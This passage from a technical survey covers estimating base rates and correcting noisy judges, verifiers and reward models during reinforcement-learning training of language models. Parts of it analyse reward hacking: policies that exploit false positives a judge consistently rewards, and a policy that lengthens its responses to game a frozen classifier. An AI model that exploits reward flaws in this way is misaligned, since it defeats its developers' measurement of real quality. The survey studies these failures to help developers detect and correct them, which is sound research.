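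Averaging calibrated probabilities is the natural choice under covariate shift. But González and colleagues explain that it can fail there too, if a kind of response that was rare in the original data becomes common during training. The classifier had few examples from which to learn the right probabilities for such responses. The same problem affects a judge when an exploit was missing from the calibration set.

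They also describe local covariate shift, in which only part of a class becomes more common. Something similar happens when a policy improves by different amounts on easy and hard prompts. In the earlier example with these two types of prompt, suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 0.10 on both. After training, the true base rate over all prompts is 0.73, but Rogan–Gladen with the old pooled error rates gives 0.66. Applying the formula to each type separately and averaging the results removes the error.

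Moreo's 2025 paper shows why a better method is unlikely to remove the need for an assumption. It proves that a perfect method for any one of three tasks on shifted data would solve the other two: calibrating a classifier, estimating the base rate, and predicting the classifier's accuracy. Recalibrating a judge on new outputs without labels is therefore equally hard, and also requires an assumption about how the outputs changed.

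### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on what the last audit found and whether the developer can label more responses.

| Situation | Estimator | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates unchanged, pass/fail judge | Rogan–Gladen | An estimate below 0 or above 1, or a very wide interval |
| Error rates unchanged, several classes | BBSE | Negative weights or a smallest singular value near zero |
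| Error rates unchanged, informative probabilities | EM after bias-corrected calibration | An estimate stuck at 0 or 1, or a poor match to the new scores |
| Error rates unchanged, few responses at each of many checkpoints | Moving average or online label-shift method | A lag after sudden changes |
| Error rates unchanged only within each type of prompt | Rogan–Gladen for each type, then a weighted average | Too few labels for some types |
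| Predictive values unchanged | Average of calibrated scores | Fresh labels that differ from the scores on average |
| Error rates and predictive values both changed, or no recent audit | PPI++ with fresh random labels | An interval no narrower than from the labels alone |
| Judge accepts or rejects nearly everything | Fresh labels alone | Too few labels for the precision needed |

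## Correcting scores, thresholds and rewards

A developer who has estimated the new base rate can update a judge's probabilities and cutoffs without changing the judge. Under label shift, this correction is exact and takes one line of arithmetic. Rewards need separate treatment because training relies on comparisons between scores, and much of a new base rate's effect on a score cancels out in those comparisons.

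### Updating a score

The developer makes the same adjustment as the second step of the EM algorithm, but with the new base rate already estimated. Written in odds, it multiplies a score's old odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

Here $s$ is the old score, $s'$ the corrected one, $\pi_0$ the base rate that the old score assumes and $\pi_1$ the current base rate. In case A, where the reward follows the true label, the prior odds rise from 3:7 to 30:7, so the ratio of new to old odds is 10. A response with a score of 0.5 had even odds of being acceptable and now has odds of 10:1, which is a probability of 0.91. On a batch of very hard prompts with a base rate of 0.05, the ratio is about 0.12 and the same score corresponds to a probability of 0.11.

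| Score at the old base rate of 0.30 | Corrected for 0.05 | Corrected for 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Cutoffs on the old scores move in the opposite direction. A developer who wants to keep every response that is more likely acceptable than not would have used a cutoff of 0.5 at the start of the run, but needs 0.09 in case A. A filter that admits only responses with at least a 95% chance of being acceptable needs a cutoff of 0.66 in case A, and leaving it at 0.95 discards good training data. On the hard prompts, the same filter needs a cutoff of 0.994, and leaving it at 0.95 admits responses with only a 70% chance of being acceptable.

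A pass/fail judge leaves the developer less to adjust. In case A, correcting for label shift raises the probability attached to an acceptance from 0.79 to 0.97 and the probability attached to a rejection from 0.05 to 0.32, but the developer still has only two groups of responses to keep or discard.

Small errors in the estimated base rate do little harm here. If the developer used 0.77 or 0.85 instead of 0.81, a score of 0.5 would become 0.89 or 0.93. Assuming label shift does much more harm in case B, where the reward follows the judge's verdict, because the old figure of 79% for accepted responses is still correct. Adjusting it for the true new base rate of 0.67 would raise it to 95%, and using the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.92 would raise it to 99%.

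### Which base rate the scores assume

The formula needs $\pi_0$, but a prompted judge has no training set to calculate it from. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied this problem in Jev, the commercial judge described earlier, and in two open models. All three are typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller supplies. The researchers used five public datasets (two of requests to digital assistants, and one each of financial news, hate speech and questions sorted by type) and resampled the test sets to change the class mix without changing the content of each class.

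They replaced the missing base rate with the model's average predicted probabilities on unlabelled development examples, which they call the implicit prior. It can be far from the true base rate. On the financial news, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41%, but 59.5% of the examples were neutral.

The EM algorithm worked better when started from the class shares implied by the model's scores (the implicit prior) than from the true class shares, even though the implicit prior was inaccurate. Under simulated shift, Jev's calibration error on financial news was 0.107 without correction. EM reduced it to 0.089 when started from the implicit prior, but increased it to 0.172 when started from the true shares. The starting point has to be the one the scores imply, as Alexandari and colleagues also recommend, because otherwise the algorithm treats the model's bias as a change in the class mix.

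The gains were modest, though. On hate speech, EM with the implicit prior lowered Jev's calibration error under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Running EM after recalibrating on labelled development data, using the bias-corrected temperature scaling described in the previous section, lowered it to 0.071. Most of the error was there before any shift, so a developer who has a calibration set should use it to recalibrate the scores before correcting for the base rate. Ordinary temperature scaling was not enough, because its calibration error grew more under shift than that of the raw probabilities in 31 of 35 combinations of system and dataset. Another label-free method, which divides each probability by the model's output on an empty input such as "N/A", made the error much worse, raising it to 0.472 for Jev on financial news.

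Iqbal and colleagues compared how changes in class mix affected Jev and DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller language model fine-tuned on each dataset. Across 50 moderate changes, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the fine-tuned model's on only one dataset, by 1.7 points. Across 2,000 simulated changes, the average difference was at most one point on every dataset. But with a threshold chosen to accept the most confident 80% of verdicts, one change raised Jev's error rate on accepted hate-speech items by 22 points. The small average difference is therefore little reassurance to a developer who relies on a confidence threshold, because a training run produces one particular shift.

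Multiplying a score of exactly zero cannot correct it. Jev's API rounds probabilities to two decimals, and it gave the correct option a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. The resampling also guaranteed label shift, as in most tests of quantification methods.

### Checking calibration without new labels

A developer who has corrected the scores may want to know whether they are now calibrated. Under label shift this is possible without labels for the new responses. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, estimate the share of acceptable responses at each score from the old labels and the new scores:

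$$\hat P(\text{acceptable} \mid s) = \frac{w_1 \times \text{share of calibration responses that are acceptable and score near } s}{\text{share of new responses that score near } s}.$$

The weight $w_1$ is the factor by which the acceptable class has grown, as estimated by BBSE or a similar method. "Near" means in the same bin. For the running judge's acceptances in case A, the estimate is 2.7 × 0.27 / 0.749 = 0.97. The judge's old score for them was 0.79, so the estimated gap is 18 points. For its rejections, the estimate is 0.32 and the old score was 0.05. LaSCal averages such gaps over all bins to estimate the calibration error, then searches for the temperature $T$ that minimizes it.

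In tests on photographs, wildlife pictures and product reviews, LaSCal had the lowest calibration error or matched the best method. EM after bias-corrected calibration came second. The other methods included temperature scaling on the old data and three methods designed for covariate shift. LaSCal's lead was clearest on a set of photographs with 100 classes, about half of which had fewer than 30 labelled examples. All the shifts were artificial. On the photographs, for example, the old data had ten times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest, and the new data had equal numbers.

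For a judge with two classes, a temperature is unsuitable for correcting a large shift. Dividing the log-odds by $T$ leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but in case A it should become 0.91. No single temperature can correct both the judge's acceptances and its rejections, because moving acceptances from 0.79 to 0.97 requires a temperature of about 0.4, while moving rejections from 0.05 to 0.32 requires about 4. The method's error estimate is more useful. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that it works with any method of adjusting scores, so a developer could use it to check the odds correction or to fit an adjustment with an added constant. However, the estimate still relies on the label shift assumption. In case B, the same calculation would put the share of accepted responses that are acceptable at 99%, when it is actually 79%.

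### Decisions that stay the same

The odds correction multiplies every score's odds by the same positive number, so it never changes the order of the scores. A developer who samples 16 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score will keep the same response after the correction. A preference pair made from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses will also stay the same. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the correction adds the same constant to every log-odds score, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

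The correction changes the spacing between scores. For example, if three responses to one prompt score 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95, and GRPO uses these scores directly as rewards, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Correcting for case A changes the scores to 0.34, 0.91 and 0.99, and the advantages to −1.40, +0.55 and +0.85. The middle response now has a clearly positive advantage because it is probably acceptable at the new base rate. Using log-odds as the reward avoids this change, because the correction adds 2.3 to all three log-odds and leaves the advantages the same.

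Scores rank responses reliably only within a prompt, or among prompts with the same base rate. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck math solutions that a verifier had accepted. For problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. For problems that took five to eight attempts, 49% were wrong. This difference could arise even if the verifier's error rates were the same for both groups, because problems that take more attempts have lower base rates of correct solutions, which makes an accepted solution less likely to be correct. When a language model replaced the experts, it judged only 12% and 24% of the accepted solutions to be wrong.

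Sampling more responses therefore brings in more prompts whose "best" response is wrong. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 16,241 pairs drawn from 16 attempts per problem, and it averaged 20.7 on five math benchmarks. Training on 5,246 pairs from two attempts per problem gave an average of 21.7. Correcting for each prompt's base rate would not change which response wins within a pair, but the developer could use it to identify which pairs to leave out.

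### Decisions that change

Uncorrected numbers are most directly misleading when a developer sets a limit on bad outputs. Suppose the developer allows at most 20% unacceptable responses. In case A, the judge rejects 25% of responses, so the policy appears to break the limit, but the true share of unacceptable responses is 19%. A method such as Safe RLHF, which raises the penalty weight for as long as the limit appears to be broken, would keep raising it for a policy that already complies, probably making the policy less helpful.

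The developer can either correct the estimate or convert the limit. At a base rate of 0.80, the running judge accepts 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 74% of responses, so a true limit of 20% corresponds to a limit of 26% on the judge's rejection rate. With the 1,000 calibration labels assumed earlier, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so an estimate of 19% is not convincingly below 20%.

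If the run follows case B, the corrected estimate is dangerously low. The judge rejects 16% of responses, which looks safely within the limit, and the correction lowers the estimate to 8%, but the true share is 33%. A developer should have a recent audit before relaxing a safety limit based on this formula.

The same conversion applies to stopping rules. A rule meant to end training when 95% of responses are actually acceptable should trigger when the classifier accepts 86%. Choosing the best checkpoint needs no correction, because with fixed error rates a higher acceptance rate always means a higher base rate. Reports of progress should use corrected rates, because the raw verdicts understate the gain.

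Adding several scores together can turn a change of spacing into a change of order. Suppose the reward is the sum of a helpfulness probability and a safety probability, and the helpfulness classifier's scores need the tenfold correction:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Corrected helpfulness | Corrected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| Response 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 1.68 |

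The correction changes the winner from response 2 to response 1. The developer can avoid this reversal by summing log-odds, because the correction then raises both sums by the same amount.

### Taking the noise out of a reward

The odds correction gives the best estimate for an individual response, and the developer has to update it whenever the base rate moves. A reward can use a different formula that contains no base rate:

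$$\hat r = \frac{v - \mathrm{FPR}}{J},$$

where $v$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. For the running judge, an acceptance becomes 1.125 and a rejection −0.125. Acceptable responses then earn 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and unacceptable ones earn 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. These are the rewards that a perfect verifier would give. Pure label shift leaves both the false-positive rate and $J$ alone, so the formula needs no update during such a run.

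The corrected reward is right only on average, and it is very noisy when the judge is weak. For the earlier judge with a $J$ of 0.2, an acceptance becomes a reward of +3 and a rejection becomes a reward of −2.

Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how much the noise slows learning. In the model that Rad and colleagues use, learning speed is proportional to $J/\sigma_r$, the gap in average advantage between good and bad responses. Their rule of thumb is that a verifier with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. For the running judge, the formula gives 77% of a perfect verifier's speed at a base rate of 0.30 and 50% at 0.05, so noise slows learning most on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

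They tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, by flipping the results of the unit tests at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, the success rates were:

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
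| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of $J$, as predicted. The table can't confirm that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, because they all stopped at the same step. The prediction that they catch up applies only without a KL penalty. With one, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model, and a lower $J$ weakens the reward's pull. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the final success rate is then strictly lower with a noisy verifier than with a clean one, however long training lasts.

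*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly challenges the idea that more compute can make up for noisy rewards. The paper reports experiments that trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, with controlled errors in the reward and varying numbers of responses per prompt. Extra responses brought sharply diminishing returns, and the gap in accuracy persisted. This is good evidence against using more responses per prompt as a remedy, but weaker evidence against the theory. In the theory's equations, extra responses make each update less erratic but do not enlarge the average update, so training for more steps would be a fairer test.

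In the same experiments, false negatives did more damage than false positives. This contradicts the table, where false positives did more damage on the Python problems at a $J$ of 0.3. The base rate may explain part of the difference. At a base rate of 0.13, the formula $J/\sigma_r$ gives 1.6 for the verifier that only makes false negatives and 0.7 for the one that only makes false positives. At a base rate of 0.60, it gives 0.8 and 0.9, so the order reverses. The order switches at a base rate of one half, and models usually solve grade-school math problems more often than programming problems. But in the run by Mroueh described earlier, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters started at only 21% on grade-school math, so the base rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

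### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO's normalization of each group's rewards undoes any correction of the form "multiply by a positive number and add a constant". Take the earlier group of eight responses, three of them accepted:

| | Raw verdict | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (3) | 1 | 1.125 |
| Rejected (5) | 0 | −0.125 |
| Mean | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Standard deviation | 0.484 | 0.605 |
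| Advantage if accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Advantage if rejected | −0.77 | −0.77 |

With a pass/fail judge, normalizing rewards within a group cancels any correction that gives every acceptance in the group one value and every rejection a lower one, because such a correction only shifts and rescales the verdicts. Replacing the verdicts with the corrected probabilities 0.97 and 0.32, for example, would still give normalized rewards of +1.29 and −0.77. Correction can still matter when the reward is a sum of verdicts. If a helpfulness verdict with a $J$ of 0.8 and a safety verdict with a $J$ of 0.4 have equal weight, a real gain in helpfulness counts twice as much on average as a real gain in safety. Dividing each verdict by its own $J$ before adding them makes the two gains count equally, and they still do after the sum is normalized.

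Published methods therefore apply the correction after the normalization or replace the divisor. El Mansouri and colleagues use a new divisor based on an estimate of the variance of the true labels. To estimate it, they calculate the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that the judge's random errors would produce. For the group above, the new divisor is 0.53, and the advantages become +1.48 and −0.89. If only one of the eight responses had been accepted, its advantage would rise from +2.6 to +4.7.

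The method increases all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so it does not separate correct acceptances from mistaken ones. It only changes the weight of each prompt, giving more to those with nearly unanimous verdicts. These include hard prompts with a single acceptance, which is the kind of acceptance most likely to be wrong.

For the same reason, mistakes in measuring the error rates matter less here than in estimating a base rate. A wrong false-positive rate adds a constant, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the developer also keeps the divisor fixed, a wrong $J$ changes only the size of the updates, unless its sign is wrong.

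### What the corrected rewards achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues mostly tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They first flipped correct rewards at random. On grade-school math, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for training without noise. At rates of 0.4 and 0.5, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%.

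They then used real reward models, converting the scores to pass or fail, and measured the error rates beforehand on a fifth of the training problems. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B-RM, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other. They created the wrong answers for the measurement by altering numbers in correct solutions and inserting bugs into correct code. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect, in which case the true false-positive rates were higher than the measured ones.

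Noise removal probably does not account for all of these gains. With light random noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% after corrected training, compared with 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularizes training. A simpler possible explanation is that, under Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates for all prompts, dividing the reward by $J$ is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by $J$ and taking larger steps. A run with a weaker penalty and no correction would test this. Gupta and Joshi add that the main runs did not use clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

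The results for standard GRPO are also hard to interpret. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school math:

| Reward model | No correction | Reward formula only | Formula and new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Under the cancellation argument, the first two columns should differ only by chance. They differ by 3.7 points in one row and 0.8 in the other, in opposite directions. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, so chance differences between runs could be as large as the correction's effect. More repetitions would settle whether they are.

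Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction turns the verdict into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, like the formula above, so it needs both error rates and becomes noisy when $J$ is small. The forward correction adjusts the weights in the policy update and needs only the false-negative rate. For example, accepted responses can get a weight equal to the false-negative rate, and rejected ones a weight equal to that rate minus 1. For the judge in the running example, these weights are +0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for acceptable responses and −0.8 for unacceptable ones. The difference is $J$, so the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, even though the weights were calculated without the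 false-positive rate.

The method needs only the false-negative rate, which is a practical advantage with rule-based checkers because they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule checker in this study rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. As mentioned earlier, the method rechecks about a tenth of the rejections during the run, so it can track changes in the false-negative rate, unlike a measurement made before training.

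When the experimenters made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. In one case, uncorrected noise also reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on a separate set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

### Errors that repeat

All these corrections assume random errors, but real verifiers' errors are seldom random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the false positives of programming tests as persistent. A wrong program that passes earns the corrected reward of 1.125 every time the policy writes it, so its rewards never average out to zero.

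The ideal reweighting from the earlier cases shows what follows. At a fixed KL penalty, dividing the running judge's scores by 0.8 has the same effect as making the penalty a fifth weaker:

| The judge's errors | Base rate with raw rewards | Base rate with corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| The same verdict for the same text (case B) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| One exploit that scores 3 (case C) | 0.54 | 0.39 |

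When errors are random, the correction works fully as intended and matches a perfect verifier. In case B, the base rate still improves a little, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.53 to 0.66. In case C, the correction makes the policy worse because it strengthens the incentive to use the exploit along with every other incentive. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either published method against an exploitable false positive.

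The forward correction did not help against another kind of repeated error, even when it was given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested it in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which disputes the claim that this kind of training tolerates bad data. In their experiments, as Gupta and Joshi describe them, the wrong reference answers were ones that the model itself had produced. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

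The likely reason is that a single pair of rates averages over two very different groups of questions. The verifier is nearly perfect on questions where the reference answer is right. When the reference answer is one of the model's own mistakes, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts the wrong answer that the model already tends to give, so $J$ is negative for that question. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong, the pooled $J$ is still well above zero, and dividing by it pushes the policy harder towards the wrong answer on those questions. A correction would have to reverse the sign of the reward on them, so the developer would need to know which reference answers are wrong. The only remedy that worked was to recheck the reference answers and replace the wrong ones.

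## Retraining the classifier when its error rates have moved

If an audit finds that both the classifier's error rates and its predictive values have changed, adjusting the old scores will not repair them, and the developer has to change the classifier. Training it on fresh human labels is the most reliable way to do this and the most expensive. Cheaper methods replace some or all of those labels with an assumption:

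| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the old labels | The old labelled data, and its probability under the old and current policies | The old data includes every kind of response that the policy now writes |
| Adapt to unlabelled outputs | Responses from the current policy | Whatever separated good responses from bad ones before still does |
| Label new outputs automatically | A verifier, or a set of human demonstrations | The automatic labels are right |
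| Label new outputs by hand | Annotators | The annotators apply the same rubric as before, and exploits rarely fool them |

In case B, where the reward follows the judge's verdict, a developer who only wants to measure progress can keep the judge and average its calibrated scores. But training on the judge's reward cannot raise the base rate above 0.79, so further progress requires a new classifier that can find the bad responses the judge accepts.

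### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original human comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. Let $p$ be the policy that wrote the old responses and $q$ the current one. A comparison in which annotators preferred $x_1$ to $x_0$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{q(x_1)\,q(x_0)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_0)}.$$

If both responses have become three times as likely, the pair gets a weight of nine. With these weights, the average loss on the old pairs equals, in expectation, the loss on pairs from the current policy. The method needs no new labels or responses, but it assumes that annotators would still judge each pair as they did before.

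Their case for reweighting is that the usual reward model is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the best model for the current policy however many old comparisons the developer collects. For example, a reward model might be so simple that it can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The starting policy writes mostly short answers, where extra detail helps, so the reward model learns "longer is better". After training, the policy writes mostly long answers, where extra length is padding, and "shorter is better" would be more accurate. The reward model would still learn "longer is better" if the developer added a million more comparisons of mostly short answers. The argument holds only if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption in practice.

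Exact weights can greatly reduce the effective size of a data set. In case C, where the policy has found an exploitable false positive, the exploit appeared once in the original 1,000 responses and now makes up 20% of the outputs. Reweighting individual responses to match would give that one label a fifth of the total weight. By the usual formula, the effective sample size would then be about 25, meaning the 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 25 equally weighted ones.

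Ackermann and colleagues limit the problem by raising each weight to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times as likely to write then gets a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. In their main experiments, they also mix a tenth of the current policy into the denominator, which caps the weight at about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely gets a weight of about 0.90. With these settings, the exploit in case C would get less than 1% more weight than an ordinary rejected response.

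The method still produced better policies. In the experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaced human annotators, both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. After three stages with a retrained reward model, it won 73.6% of the time (both figures are averages over three runs). When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model in a single run, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On short chatbot questions, the gains were only about 3 points. Retraining the reward model twice added 19% to the running time.

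How much of this comes from the weights is unclear, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each stage, the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model, so the policy can move further. Single runs on the summaries separated some of the changes:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimizer and the value network | 60.0% |
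| PPO, changing only the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model. Retraining the reward model adds another 1.1 points after two stages and 4.2 after three. Each method was run only once, and results in the main experiment varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, so this is weak evidence for differences of this size.

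Even the remaining gain may not come from the weighting. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 turns the weight of 1.1 into about 20, yet win rates at five settings stayed between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the effect of the weighting can't be separated from the effect of retraining. Retraining alone could help, since a new reward model may make different mistakes and stop rewarding exploits that worked only on the old one.

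Better evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which each action is a pair of numbers and the reward model is a tiny network. With exact weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. The old data covers the whole space fairly well in that setting, but a sample of text responses covers very little of what a language model can write.

### Adapting to unlabelled outputs

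A developer can also show the reward model what the policy now writes, without saying which responses are good. One such method starts from a symptom that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, observed during training: the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Each MetaRM training step has two parts:

1. Move the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that spreads out its scores for the current policy's responses to each prompt.
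2. Compute the usual gradient on a batch of old human comparisons at these moved parameters, then apply it to the original parameters.

The effect is to learn more from old comparisons that also help to separate the new responses. Dou and colleagues retrained the reward model and then the policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, for four or five rounds. In each round, human raters compared its responses with the starting model's on 100 prompts. This table shows the percentage of prompts on which they preferred the trained model:

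| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 |

Each task ends with a decline. With 100 prompts, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but GPT-4's ratings fell in the same rounds. In the fourth round of the dialogue task, the reward kept rising, so the developers could not have used it to decide when to stop. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they needed GPT-4 or human ratings for that.

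They also showed that MetaRM spreads out the scores of new responses while keeping about the same accuracy on old comparisons. Neither result shows that it ranks the new responses correctly. In case C, the reward model already separates the exploit clearly from other responses, scoring it 3 against their 1 or 0. That ranking is wrong, and spreading the scores further could make the problem worse.

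Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, take a different approach, called DIAL, which aims to give old and new responses similar embeddings in the reward model. A component called a critic estimates the distance between the two sets of embeddings, and training adjusts the embeddings to shrink it. At the same time, the reward model learns to predict the old human preferences from these embeddings. The old preferences carry over to the new responses if good new responses end up near good old ones.

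Most of the DIAL experiments tested changes in language or style, not changes in the policy. For example, a reward model trained on English legal questions agreed with human preferences on 60% of Korean translations, and DIAL raised this to 68%. One experiment used DIAL during PPO training. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, and the experimenters adapted the reward model to the latest responses after every pass over the data. Across three runs, the policy learned faster than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

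Under label shift, matching the two distributions can hide a change in the share of acceptable responses. If the embeddings of old and new responses had exactly the same distribution, their scores would too, so a threshold that accepted 30% of the old responses would accept 30% of the new ones, even if 81% of the new ones were acceptable. A reward model with perfectly matched embeddings might still rank responses to the same prompt correctly, but its average score could not rise as the responses improved. Wu and Choudhury warn of a related failure, in which the method matches the wrong groups. If the old task is to pick the vegetable out of a list of fruit, and the new task is to pick the fruit out of a list of vegetables, the reward model can align fruit with vegetables and learn the wrong rule.

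*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) creates artificial preference labels from the trained policy's responses. The method samples ten responses to each instruction and groups them by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and a response from another group becomes the rejected one. The method then retrains the reward model on these pairs and the old human comparisons, and retrains the policy from the starting model. The labelling assumes that the most common answer is the best, the same assumption that led to collapse in the majority-vote experiments described earlier.

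Another version of their method creates no labels. It trains the reward model to represent what two responses to the same instruction have in common and discard the rest. This is nearly the opposite of MetaRM, which pushes the scores of such responses apart. Both methods reportedly improved results, so some of the benefit may come from something they share, such as an extra round of training.

On 805 instructions, human raters preferred the policy to a reference model 55.1% of the time after PPO, 57.4% after the version with artificial preferences, and 56.5% after the other version. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method with artificial preferences, it did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons, including the one on the Pythia summaries, where it scored 57.1% and PPO scored 62.9%. But for the summaries, they trained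 it on a third fewer samples than they used for PPO.

Newer methods update the reward model continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layer, which avoids retraining the whole model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step using the policy's latest responses. Like the self-updating confidence scorers described earlier, these methods add no outside information about quality, so they probably cannot correct an exploit that the old preferences already favor.

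### Labels that need no annotator

Some tasks supply fresh labels automatically. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train a reward model to score partial solutions by how likely the policy is to complete them correctly. A verifier checks each final answer, and the result becomes the label for every partial solution that led to it.

This kind of reward model goes out of date even if it starts out perfect. Suppose the starting policy correctly completes a half-finished proof 20% of the time, and the trained policy does so 70% of the time. The correct score for the same text has risen from 0.2 to 0.7. This is concept shift, and it occurs even though the verifier hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues therefore keep updating the reward model on the policy's recent solutions.

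They also balance the training data, because a policy that solves most of its problems produces few failures to learn from. They note that a score trained this way helps tell good partial solutions from bad ones but is no longer strictly a probability of success. A developer who needs probabilities would have to recalibrate the scores at the policy's actual success rate.

Human demonstrations can provide labels too. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish the policy's responses from responses written by people, and rewards the policy for resembling the human ones. No one has to annotate the responses because the developer knows where each one came from. With a frozen classifier, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to raise its reward by writing longer responses, and their average length grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. Refitting the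 classifier on the policy's latest responses suppressed this shortcut. Because the labels record only who wrote a response, not how good it is, the method is less suitable once a policy writes better answers than those in the demonstrations.

### Collecting new human labels

Fresh labels can correct the classifier's errors on an exploit because training has made the exploit common. In case C, a random sample of 1,000 current responses would contain about 200 examples of the exploit, compared with one in the original sample. Retraining on new labels dates back to at least 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* described collecting more samples during a run and periodically retraining the reward model.

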